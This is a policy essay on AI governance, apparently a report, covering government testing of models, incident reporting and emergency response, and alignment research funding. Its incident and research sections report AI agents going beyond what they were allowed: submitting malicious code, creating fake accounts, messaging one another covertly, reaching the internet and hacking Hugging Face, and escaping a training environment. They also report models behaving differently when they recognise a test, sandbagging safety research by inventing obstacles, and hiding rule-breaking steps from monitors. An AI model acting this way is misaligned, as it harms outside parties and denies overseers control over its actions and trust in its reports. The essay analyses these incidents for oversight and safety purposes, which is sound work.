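| High-school competition mathematics | 98.6 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

All three models score close to the maximum on the last two, so those scores do little to show which is better. The gap appears on the harder tasks. CAISI built the software test and has not published it, so developers cannot train their models on it.

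CAISI combines such scores using a method that psychologists developed for exams. Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is 1/(1 + e<sup>−(θ − δ)</sup>). CAISI then rescales the abilities so that 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. In CAISI's April evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, the model scored 800, against 1,260 for GPT-5.5. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

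CAISI expresses a gap in months by finding an American model with a similar score. GLM-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and in hacking it scored about the same as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In its own hacking tests, UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months for open models through most of 2025.

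CAISI also tested the safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused in ten tasks that required it to build an attack step by step. People who run an open model themselves can also remove its safeguards. Officials and companies could learn about these risks from the assessment, but by then nobody could recall the model.

### What UK AISI does, and a test that went wrong

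According to the UK government, UK AISI tests leading systems before and after release, shares its findings with developers so they can strengthen their safeguards, and works with the National Cyber Security Centre on threats. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on research into more than 30 systems and their abilities in areas such as chemistry and biology.

The UK AISI recently tested Claude Mythos 5 on hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes the design. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally available models, and the testers deliberately gave it internet access, as a real attacker would have. In nine of the 43 runs, it went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

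AISI (2026) reports that in the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI says no real-world harm resulted. It paused its highest-risk hacking tests, tightened control of internet access, began monitoring test runs as they happen and reassessed its test design. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of the work.

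The evaluation usefully revealed an alignment failure that it was not designed to detect, but that failure also means that testing can cause harm. A government that removes a dangerous model's safeguards needs a secure place to run it and has to budget for one.

### Access and authority

A voluntary system works only for as long as companies take part. In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to UK AISI, as Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported. It was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. (UK AISI had not yet resumed its highest-risk hacking tests.)

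The United States has added a second, classified channel for testing AI models. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), an executive order of June 2026 directs security agencies to build secret tests of hacking ability. If a model scores above a secret threshold, the government asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access before they release it even to selected partners. A White House official said the details were finalised in August, but did not explain what the government would measure or how it would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

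None of this gives the testers authority, but other parts of government can act without them. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* mentions that in June the US government allowed only citizens to access Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 a day later, and anyone in the world could download it. The government's authority over American companies does not extend to a foreign open model, even if CAISI can measure that model well.

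Governments also need a rule, set in advance, for which test results would justify which actions. Without one, officials will argue about what each result means after it arrives. The danger threshold that Fist and colleagues propose for automated AI research would be such a rule, once someone decided where to set it.

### What each group wants to measure

Under MIRI's plan, governments would need some way of knowing when to use the Off Switch to call a halt, and testing could provide it. Plan A needs measurement throughout, because America and China would have to agree on how capable a model is before they could raise a shared capability ceiling. Marsh puts expertise before testing, and thinks that as of 2025 only a handful of people across the three branches of the US government understood where AI was heading. An official who doesn't see why AI that automates AI research is dangerous would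 not know how to interpret a test showing that a model can do it.

Supporters of American dominance want to know how far ahead the United States is. NIST (2026) lists tracking competition with China among CAISI's areas of focus. When CAISI published an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek's models, NIST quoted the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying it was clear that "American AI dominates". Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's plan would also require measuring rivals, to know when a project has become threatening enough to sabotage. CAISI could test DeepSeek V4 because anyone can download it, but assessing a secret project would require espionage.

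Narayanan and Kapoor agreed in the joint essay that governments should build expertise and can help evaluate models. Given their view of AI, the main use of this capacity would be to adapt ordinary rules as products spread. CAISI already does some work of this kind. According to NIST, it has an agreement to support the evaluation of AI systems that federal agencies are considering buying.

These groups could share staff, computers and secure rooms, but they would need different tests. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* directs the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". That focus suits a race or ordinary regulation better than the halt MIRI wants, because MIRI mainly fears AI systems that escape human control. UK AISI's investigation of why Mythos 5 left its exercise is closer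 to what MIRI would need. The centre must also oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology and ensure American dominance of international standards, so China would probably not accept it as the judge of whether countries were complying with a treaty.

### Size, staff and position

Fist and colleagues want CAISI to have a staff of 184 and at least $84 million a year. That budget would be about eight times the centre's current $10 million and close to what UK AISI already receives, judging by ABC News's comparison.

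Some hiring problems would remain even with more money. Marsh notes that federal salaries are low even compared with those at nonprofits, and that managers who know little about AI may put off good candidates. Requiring staff to share the administration's politics would reduce the number of candidates further and make their advice worse. Marsh suggests borrowing people from universities and nonprofits that would keep paying most of their salaries, creating a reserve corps of AI specialists, and putting the best recruits in small teams with a wide remit. Marsh also wants a joint committee of Congress, lasting perhaps two years, with its own expert staff and the power to demand confidential information from the companies.

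Other proposals would place testers inside companies or give them a direct line to senior officials. Testers inside a company could observe a model during training, when the developer can still change course easily. A direct line would help an urgent warning reach someone with the power to act on it. Both ideas would strengthen the links between testing and the other three parts of the system, which more staff at CAISI would not do by itself.

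### What a good test costs

Most tests give tasks to a model, but the most direct way to learn whether a model would help a person do something dangerous is an experiment with people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published by Hong and colleagues in February 2026, reports one. The researchers randomly divided 153 novices into a group that could use AI models and a group that had only the internet. During the summer of 2025, the participants worked in a real laboratory on tasks that together resemble part of the process of producing a virus.

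In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the other group, but the difference was not significant. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. AI models do very well on written biology tests, so a government that relied only on those tests might have concluded that AI was helping novices much more than it was.

The result offers limited reassurance because the two percentages represent only four and five people. With so few successes, the difference would have been statistically significant only if AI had made completion about two and a half to three times as common, so the experiment could easily have missed a doubling. Detecting smaller effects would require many more volunteers.

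A testing body would also need to repeat such an experiment. The experiment took a laboratory, 153 people and a summer, and by the time the results came out, developers had replaced the models tested. A government can't learn from it what the models of December 2026 would do for a novice. To keep such evidence current, a testing body would need a permanent laboratory and a steady supply of volunteers, and it would still be reporting on models some months old.

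### What outsiders may ask

Evaluators also need more than access to a finished model. When METR studied the risk of losing control of AI at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, it had to justify every question in advance, as Ajeya Cotra describes in Planned Obsolescence.

METR had to decide what argument it wanted to make about the risk before it saw the evidence, and then write questions to get the information that argument needed. For instance, it asked whether any model reasoned in an internal code instead of English, and all four companies answered that theirs did not. METR's contacts at the companies passed the answers to their superiors, and lawyers and communications staff reviewed them before METR received an official response. A friend of Cotra's compared the process to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked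 doors.

METR also placed one employee inside a company to look for weaknesses. For three weeks, the employee could not tell even their own manager how the work was going. Cotra is still enthusiastic about embedded assessments and wants more of them, presumably because someone on site can investigate unexpected findings.

CAISI's agreements with companies are voluntary, like METR's, so it has little leverage if a company declines to answer, though a government agency might get better terms than a private body. Congress could give CAISI a legal right to information, which would probably improve the quality of its work more than a larger budget would.

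### Models that recognise a test

Models also often recognise that they are being tested. The blogger cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that in 43% of the transcripts from one of Anthropic's audits, Claude Mythos 5.2 appeared to treat the situation as a test and let that influence a real choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. Anthropic has published little about how much better or worse this awareness makes the models behave, so outsiders cannot correct for it.

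Suppose two governments agree to pause when a model can complete half of a set of AI research tasks. A model that could complete 60% might complete only 45% when it recognises the test, so development would continue. If the threshold is for misconduct, the model might behave better under observation than it does at work. A model that acts differently when tested would weaken MIRI's trigger, Plan A's ceiling and the threshold that Fist and colleagues propose, possibly all at the same time.

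Some limits don't depend on a model showing its full abilities in tests. MIRI's cap on training runs, for example, relies on counting the chips' operations, which a model can't alter by holding back. Test results are also still useful, because a model can hide an ability but can't fake one it lacks. A high score on building weapons is therefore a sound reason to stop, though a low score is a much weaker reason to go on.

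### False assurance and abuse of power

A politician may not notice that difference, and may treat a model that has passed its tests as safe. Scores also depend on the tester's methods, so a tester who misses the best way to use a model will underestimate it. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI used instructions that Z.ai had written for mathematics problems, and found that scores were 5–10% lower without them.

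Without government tests, the public would have to rely on the companies' own. By DeepSeek's figures, V4 was about as capable as American models that were two months old. CAISI chose its tests before it saw any results, included some that nobody outside could train on, and estimated the lag at eight months. The risk that tests give false assurance is therefore a poor reason not to run them, though it is a good reason not to treat a test as a licence to release a model. It is also a reason for testers to publish what their results can't rule out.

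The other worry is that expertise would make a bad government more effective. Marsh accepts that it could lead to harmful regulation or help the president's officials take control of the AI industry. Marsh considers this a minor drawback, because American institutions are fairly resistant to coups and much of the danger comes from company leaders who act in secret. Winter and Bullock add that an unprepared government would still regulate, but badly.

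These replies deal with a seizure of power better than with quieter abuses. Two former officials told the Associated Press, in the story carried by ABC News, that in the autumn of 2026 the government asked CAISI's officials to report informally to a White House office. This is one form of the direct line to senior officials that some reformers want. Supporters think it could bring the centre more influence and money, while critics fear that the White House could alter or play down findings that embarrass the industry. The Federation of American Scientists objects to the classified tests on similar grounds, because the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that the assessments be checked by federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which take no money from AI developers. The agencies would still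 make the final decision.

Publishing the evidence is the simplest safeguard, because outsiders can then check officials' claims against it. In May 2026 CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 cost less to use than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. That finding must have been unwelcome to its parent department, which promotes American AI. By November the centre had stopped publishing its research, so nobody outside the government could tell whether it was still free to reach such conclusions.

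## Reporting duties and emergency preparation

A test shows what a model could do on the day of the test. If the model causes an accident later, the government finds out only if somebody reports it, and it can respond quickly only if it has prepared. Transition plans often list three measures for this together:

- Reporting duties: companies must disclose what they build, such as new models and their safeguards, and what goes wrong.
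- Employee protection: a company may not punish staff who report a danger to the authorities, or use confidentiality agreements to silence them.
- Emergency planning: governments and companies settle in advance who decides what in an AI emergency, make sure those people have the legal power to do it, and rehearse.

Under a reporting duty, a company can report only what its managers know. Protecting employees who speak up helps when managers know about a danger and keep quiet. Neither measure is much use if the officials who receive the warning have no power to act on it, or have never thought about what they would do.

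### From an alert to a government decision

Suppose an AI company leaves agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) to do research overnight, and one copies its model's weights to rented servers in another country.

| Stage | What has to happen | What may be missing in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A monitor flags the copying and alerts an engineer | Information: the monitor may not cover research work |
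| Halt | The engineer stops the job | Authority to stop expensive work on a suspicion |
| Warning | The company tells the owner of the servers | A general duty to warn others quickly |
| Report | The company tells the government | A single federal office to call, and a deadline |
| Assessment | Officials work out what the model can do | A legal right to see the model and the company's records |
| Decision | The government has the servers shut down | Explicit power to order a halt, and a contact abroad |

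Some of these gaps have narrowed. California and the European Union have rules on reporting serious incidents, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers how the company responds to both sets of rules. But in August 2026 the Institute for Progress was still asking Congress for a federal requirement.

The last stage is the hardest. An American president could try to use emergency laws written for other purposes, but the model would keep running while lawyers worked out what those laws allow. Some members of Congress want an "AI Kill Switch" law (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, 2026). Even with such a law, an American order might not bind a server company abroad, so the US government would need a foreign government willing to trust its account and act. In September, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to share information on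 AI dangers (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026). That agreement could become the basis for contact between governments in such a case.

### The Hugging Face incident

A real case in the summer of 2026 went wrong at the first two stages. OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, with reduced safeguards and no direct internet access. Agents that got stuck on their tasks found ways to leave one another messages, reach the internet and look for the answers on other companies' computers. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

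The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the accompanying technical report.

| Date | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents exchange messages and reach the internet without permission | One internal team |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; staff trace it to a hacking test and let the test continue | On-call staff |
| 4–7 July | The agents' activity knocks out an internal service; staff rebuild it and restart the tests | Security leaders, who do not grasp what the messages mean |
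| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face, which shuts them out | Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing its source | The public |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to connect its tests with the attack | OpenAI's leaders and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | The public |

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer asking whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Hugging Face had already published news of the attack, and it also reported it to law enforcement, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

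OpenAI also had others to notify, because its agents had used four accounts on other online services and found previously unknown flaws in another company's software. OpenAI (2026) says it informed the software's maker, contacted the owners of affected services and briefed its board's safety committee. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the Alabama attorney general subpoenaed the company for more information in August, and that other states told it to preserve documents. The FBI declined to comment for Combs' *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (2026).

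OpenAI began stopping the hacking tests on 19 July and blocked them completely the next day. By 23 July staff had reported that all work with that family of models was shut down, but they found another version still running and stopped it on 29 July. If a company needs ten days to find every running copy of a model on its own computers, a government inspector would probably need longer.

Protecting employees who raise the alarm would probably have made little difference here, because OpenAI's account does not describe anyone being silenced. One team had the information, but the people who needed it did not understand its importance. A duty to report actual harm would have applied only from 11 July, when the break-in started, whereas a duty to report near misses, such as any unauthorised internet access, could have applied in late May, more than six weeks earlier. A clear rule on when to stop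 a test would have mattered most on 27 June, two weeks before the attack.

A duty to report near misses would also produce many more reports. In September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents at once and introduced a new process for staff to report problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). An agency with few experts could easily overlook an important report, much as OpenAI's own staff did in June.

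Incident reports can come late even when the victim is a government. An OpenAI agent got around restrictions on an Australian health statistics website in June, but the authorities heard about it only in September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). A reporting deadline would have shortened the delay only if OpenAI already knew what its agent had done.

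### The pauses and the 35-second stop

In August OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its development for two weeks. Fortune (2026) reports that besides the attack, the company had found that an unreleased model called Astra posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's safety policy had committed it to pause development at that level. Rules set in advance are meant to bring about such pauses, but OpenAI itself wrote this rule, judged whether the model met it and decided how long to stop.

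OpenAI also now sends its most serious alerts to staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false. The company says its new monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. But it had improved that monitoring by studying the same incident, so the claim is weaker evidence of how well the system would catch an unfamiliar one.

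The next escape came on 20 September, when a research model got out of a restricted training environment and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a question. TechSpot reports that the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. Kahn (2026) concludes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security upgrades OpenAI made after the July attack had not been enough.

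On 25 September OpenAI announced that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any work in which they used tools. The pause ended on 1 October, and according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company now trains these models without live internet access. It abandoned the training run of the model that had escaped and planned to start a new run. No government ordered the pause. President Trump said that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". OpenAI has promised to argue for international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

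OpenAI has since built a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that the system is connected to all research jobs in which models produce output, and that these jobs stop if the system itself breaks down. This should prevent a repeat of September, when the shutdown mechanism failed. The system would not have helped in June, because the 35 seconds start when somebody decides to stop a job, and the staff on duty decided not to. It also can't stop a copy of a model running on someone else's servers.

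### What response plans recommend

OpenAI's plan for incidents in which a model acts against its developers' intentions is mostly about who makes decisions. The company is working out how to respond to each kind of behaviour, and who may pause work, isolate computers, notify outsiders and approve a restart. A rule about who may approve a restart would have been useful in July, when staff restarted the hacking tests two days after opening a security investigation.

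*Deployment corrections* (2023), an older framework, includes emergency shutdown among its options for models that turn out to be dangerous after release. Emergency shutdown is no longer an option once anyone can download the weights. Barnett and Scher want plans for an AI system that has escaped from its developer. Those plans would have to include finding the copies and getting the owners of the computers running them, possibly in several countries, to switch them off.

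OpenAI advises other organisations to expect cyberattacks by groups of AI agents that share discoveries and keep working without human direction. It recommends several independent layers of defence, because such agents will find the weak point in any single layer. It also recommends that defenders continually test their defences with their own AI agents. The White House's Action Plan would add AI to the government's existing instructions for responding to cyber incidents.

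Exercises can show whether such plans work. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, held two with AI companies and other government bodies in 2024, then published a playbook for voluntarily sharing information about AI-related incidents. A useful exercise would include routine steps such as pressing the stop button and calling the official on duty. While a model was loose, OpenAI discovered that its automatic shutdown didn't work. A realistic drill might have revealed the fault earlier.

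A biological attack needs a different response, because turning off the AI system that helped the attacker would not stop the disease. The Action Plan therefore concentrates on prevention. It would require federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders, and would help suppliers share information about suspicious customers. After an attack, the speed of detection and the supply of vaccines and protective equipment would matter more than anything an AI company could do.

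### Resilience with and without a halt

These preparations overlap with the resilience measures that the diffusion plans favour, which vary in their value and their limits.

Patching software removes flaws before an attacker can use them. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reported one flaw to the software's maker on 6 July, and two days later OpenAI's agents had found another way out. Repairing flaws one at a time won't keep up with an attacker that can find many, so defenders need AI to search for them first. UK AISI found that open models trail the best closed ones by roughly four to seven months, so defenders with early access to the closed models have about that long to fix the flaws those models can find before anyone can download a similar one.

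Suppliers who screen DNA orders compare each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. A single supplier that does not screen can defeat the system. Detecting pathogens early, for example by analysing sewage, helps even if nobody knows where an outbreak came from. If infections double every four days, finding an outbreak 12 days earlier cuts the number of people infected when the response begins to one-eighth.

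The diffusion plans rely on resilience instead of drastic limits on AI. Narayanan and Kapoor want early-warning systems, incident reports and help for defenders who adopt AI. Buterin emphasizes detecting diseases and cleaning the air. All three expect capable AI to spread, so they want to protect what it might be used to attack.

Resilience would supplement a halt, because criminals could still misuse existing AI applications and downloaded open models. But MIRI does not expect better software or vaccines to contain a superintelligence. Supporters of diffusion and supporters of a halt could pay for the same sewage laboratory, though only supporters of diffusion would see its success as a reason to let AI develop further.

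### Acting too late, and powers that stay

Near-miss reports, disclosures about new models and resilience measures can all come before serious harm. That is a partial reply to a supporter of a halt who objects that subpoenas, incident reports and emergency orders all follow an accident, and that after the worst accident with a superintelligence there might be nobody left to respond. OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot", and its staff had seen signs of trouble more than six weeks earlier.

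But a warning helps only if people learn enough from it in time. OpenAI investigated the July attack, published its findings and tightened its security, yet another model escaped two months later. Emergency preparation is still worth doing because it helps with smaller accidents in any future, but the objection is a good reason not to rely on it against an AI system that nobody could stop.

The opposite worry is that governments will keep emergency powers after the emergency ends. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and later presidents renewed it every year for more than four decades. The expiry date did little to limit these powers because the president who held them could also extend them.

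That worry led Winter and Bullock to leave broader emergency powers out of their proposals. However, the abuse they cite as a warning involved powers that the government already had. Without new laws, officials would have to improvise with those existing powers. A narrower law could let the government stop one specified job for a few days, require it to publish its reasons, and end the order unless a court or the legislature agreed to extend it.

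That would suit an emergency like the one in July, but not MIRI's plan. A halt might last for decades, so the Off Switch would have to remain in force long after the events that led governments to use it. MIRI can answer that the danger would last just as long. Citizens would then have to judge whether the danger remained, which they could do only if the government kept publishing the evidence.

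## Funding for alignment research

Alignment research aims to prevent AI systems from doing things their developers do not want. Four of the eight plans call for more of it, MIRI wants it to continue during a halt, and none of the plans opposes it. But "more alignment research" can mean grants to researchers, a share of a company's compute, AI systems that do the research themselves, or work on controlling systems that may be misaligned. The plans also differ in what they expect the research to achieve.

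| Plan | Who does most of the research | What it should provide | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | People, for decades if necessary | Good reason to think development can safely resume | The halt continues |
| Plan A | Human-level AI systems in guarded data centres | A superintelligence that people can trust, by about 2040 | The pause continues, if the deal holds |
| Situational Awareness | AI systems, while the American lead lasts | Control of superintelligence before China builds it | The lead may run out first |
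| White House Action Plan | Researchers with government support | Models reliable enough for defence and other sensitive work | Those uses have to wait |
| AI as Normal Technology | Universities and companies | One safeguard among several | The other safeguards remain |

### What each plan expects

MIRI expects alignment research to be slow. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, suggests that governments might lift the halt only after researchers had spent years solving alignment problems and had agreed on which methods work. It calls relying on AI systems to do the research "an irresponsible gamble with immense stakes", because systems about as capable as people may not solve the problem quickly, and more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. The early systems would also have to be either aligned already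 or safely contained, and MIRI thinks both are unlikely.

A halt could hinder alignment research, though. The treaty would restrict work that makes general-purpose AI much more capable, and it would allow only approved methods in medium-sized training runs. Many alignment techniques are themselves new training methods. The treaty leaves an international body to decide which research to allow. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which examines how inspectors could enforce such limits, also leaves that question open.

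Plan A relies on the automation that MIRI rejects. In the interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo doubts that people could solve alignment in a decade without AI, but thinks a billion aligned AI researchers, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person, might do it in a few years. Together they would do 100 billion researcher-years of work each calendar year.

According to Alexander's account in Astral Codex Ten, Plan A's first task would be to get the AI systems that do research to the point where "they'll do good alignment research and not try to fake it". The plan would treat these systems as possibly hostile. AI systems from other companies and countries would watch everything they did, and researchers would deliberately build some misaligned models to study under strict controls.

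Plan A allows the pause to continue if alignment is still unsolved after a decade. But the AI Futures Project gives the deal only about an even chance of lasting intact until 2040, so in practice researchers have limited time. Overall, Kokotajlo thinks people will not solve these problems in time, and he puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even under Plan A.

Narayanan and Kapoor depend much less on this research, because they would still have audits, limits on access and other safeguards if it produced little. The joint essay in Asterisk gives four examples of work that both sides support: monitoring the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, studying its internal workings, finding ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves, and learning how training carries over to new situations.

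Supporters of American dominance want reliable products. In its submission to the White House, IFP (2025) proposed an interpretability programme as ambitious as the Human Genome Project. The government would offer prizes and promise to buy methods that met its criteria. IFP argued that unreliable AI was delaying military use, and that foreign customers would choose American models if they were more dependable.

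Limits on compute, such as Larsen and Dean's proposed cap, would help alignment research only indirectly. Kokotajlo has suggested reserving 80% of compute for customers and 20% for research and development. A company could follow that rule without using any of the 20% for alignment.

### Current spending

No official total exists for spending on alignment research. The clearest public example of such funding is the Alignment Project, a grant fund run by UK AISI. The British government launched it in July 2025 with £15 million. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. In its Action Plan, the White House called for a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness but did not name a sum.

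The available figures for philanthropic and company funding are weak. EA Crux Project, an unofficial wiki, estimates that outside funders gave $110–130 million to AI safety in 2024, including work on evaluations and governance as well as alignment. About half came from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. EA Crux Project's *Safety Spending at Scale* puts the worldwide total, including companies, at $700 million to $1.25 billion a year, but it also cites a model that starts from about $500 million. Such estimates depend heavily on what counts as safety.

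These figures allow only a rough comparison. The wiki's highest estimate for safety spending is less than 0.2% of the roughly $670 billion that America's biggest technology companies will spend on computing clusters in 2026. Even if that estimate left out four-fifths of safety spending, the share would still be below 1%. However, much of the computing power will serve customers, so not all of the $670 billion is spending on new capabilities.

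Companies' promises are hard to check. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured by then to a new team to build an automated alignment researcher. It disbanded the team the following year, and Fortune reported that the team had never received that much. If auditors checked how companies use their compute, as Larsen and Dean propose, outsiders could tell whether a company was keeping such a promise.

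### Ten failures that researchers can measure

More money is useful only if it leads to progress. The best recent evidence that it can is an Anthropic paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), which tested whether AI agents could reduce ten known failures in small open models. The failures included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how someone measures success).

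For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single chip and built on one another's results. The researchers scored a method on three to five benchmarks by the share of the possible improvement it achieved:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

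The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. Shares of 0.8, 0.8 and 0 on three benchmarks would have an ordinary average of 0.53 but a geometric mean of 0, so a method had to help on every benchmark. The researchers rejected any method that made a model clearly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. They also kept one benchmark hidden from the agents.

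The agents' top method improved the model's score on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each spent up to eight hours devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, so luck probably contributed to it. Even so, the agents did not seem to need human direction, since giving them a researcher's idea to start from did not improve their results.

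The agents were also cheap, at about $4 an hour each, compared with the $150 an hour paid to the human researchers. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, less than one person's eight hours, though this excludes the chips used for training. At that rate, the Alignment Project's £27 million would pay for almost nine million agent-hours. Where good tests exist, money for researchers' time is no longer the main constraint. Good tests are harder to obtain, and each failure needs more than one, because gains did not generalise when the agents worked on a single benchmark.

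Automated research also needs supervision. The monitors caught agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some agents resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance, and others hid a rule-breaking step from the automated reviewer. The monitors had code to inspect and clear rules to enforce. Supervision would have been harder for a problem with no agreed test, such as finding out what a model knows but does not reveal.

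### Judging research that has no test

Researchers who have no test for their ideas must judge which ones are promising, and AI systems are much worse at that. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' verdict 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Someone tossing a coin would do at least as well as that model about one time in 25. Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026. Two of them scored near chance and one scored below it.

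*IdeaTaste* (2026) found a similar weakness in research by AI more generally. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals based on the literature available in 2025, and the researchers compared these with papers that people published in four fields in 2026. In blind reviews, the AI proposals came closest to the human papers on presentation and fell furthest behind on expected success. The comparison somewhat favours the people, because failed ideas often go unpublished.

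These results are compatible with Anthropic's. Its agents could make up for poor judgement by trying many methods and keeping the best, but this works only with a reliable way to measure which is best. A billion AI researchers would produce far more untested ideas than people could review, and AI reviewers would have the same poor judgement. This is a serious problem for Plan A and for Aschenbrenner's race. It also supports Soares's prediction that people and AI systems working together would settle on wrong answers, although the studies show poor judgement rather than agreement on a particular mistake.

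### Models that do worse work on safety

An AI system could also do the research badly without telling anyone. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model had abandoned working solutions and invented obstacles during some safety research. The company then gave the model matched coding tasks. It completed about 10% of the graded items when the tasks were framed as safety research and about 16% when they were framed as capabilities research.

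A company that relied on GPT-6 Astra would get about three-eighths less work on safety than on capabilities for the same money. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this gap, so the company might not notice it either. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap. The gap grew during one stage of Astra's training, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts. Some of the tasks involved work such as teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI says an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of them. Plan A would need this kind of work, because its researchers would build misaligned models to study them. The researchers could give a task to someone else if a model openly refused it, but if the model quietly did poor work, they might conclude that a good idea had failed.

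### The capabilities objection

Alignment research can also speed up the development it is supposed to make safe. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers, grew largely out of alignment research and then helped turn language models into popular products. If IFP is right that unreliability holds back military use, better interpretability would remove an obstacle to using AI in weapons. The White House would welcome that, but MIRI would see it as one more reason for governments to race. A company could also have agents like Anthropic's work on capability benchmarks instead of safety benchmarks.

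One objection to public funding is that companies would do much of this research anyway, because they already have commercial reasons to make their models obedient and reliable. Public money can go to the research they neglect. IFP argues for government funding on these grounds, saying that companies have put less effort into interpretability, robustness and security than into commercial uses.

Another reply is to fund research that does little to make a model more capable, such as tests for deception or ways to contain a hostile system. This answers the objection better, but not completely, because better containment could encourage a company to build a model it would otherwise have considered too dangerous. Under a halt or a shared capability ceiling, a company would have less chance to exploit such advances. Without either, the objection is a good reason for funders to be selective about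 new training methods, but a much weaker reason not to fund tests.

### The false-confidence objection

The second objection is that research may make AI systems look safer than they are. Kokotajlo worries about failures that stay hidden until it is too late. A capable, misaligned system that understood its situation could conceal its aims for as long as it needed to. More training against tests might only teach it to behave well when tested.

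The joint essay proposes treating every AI system as possibly misaligned, which works for systems people can contain. But Alexander concedes that none of Plan A's controls would contain a true superintelligence, so anyone who built one would have to trust the alignment research.

Research can also reduce confidence. OpenAI's finding about GPT-6 Astra, for example, is a reason to trust automated safety research less. But in the comments Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, Soares expects such evidence to lead to a shutdown only if humanity is "especially competent and especially lucky". If alignment is very hard, the most valuable result of the funding might be convincing bad news, which would help only if governments acted on it.

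### What the agreement costs

Some alignment research is probably robust, meaning that it would help under rival plans. Tests that can expose deception by AI models would help a government decide whether to halt development, make accidents less likely in a race, and improve ordinary products if AI spreads slowly. But research that only makes models appear safer could do harm if alignment is very hard. Almost anyone could sign a general call for "more alignment research", but it is not robust because it covers both kinds of research.

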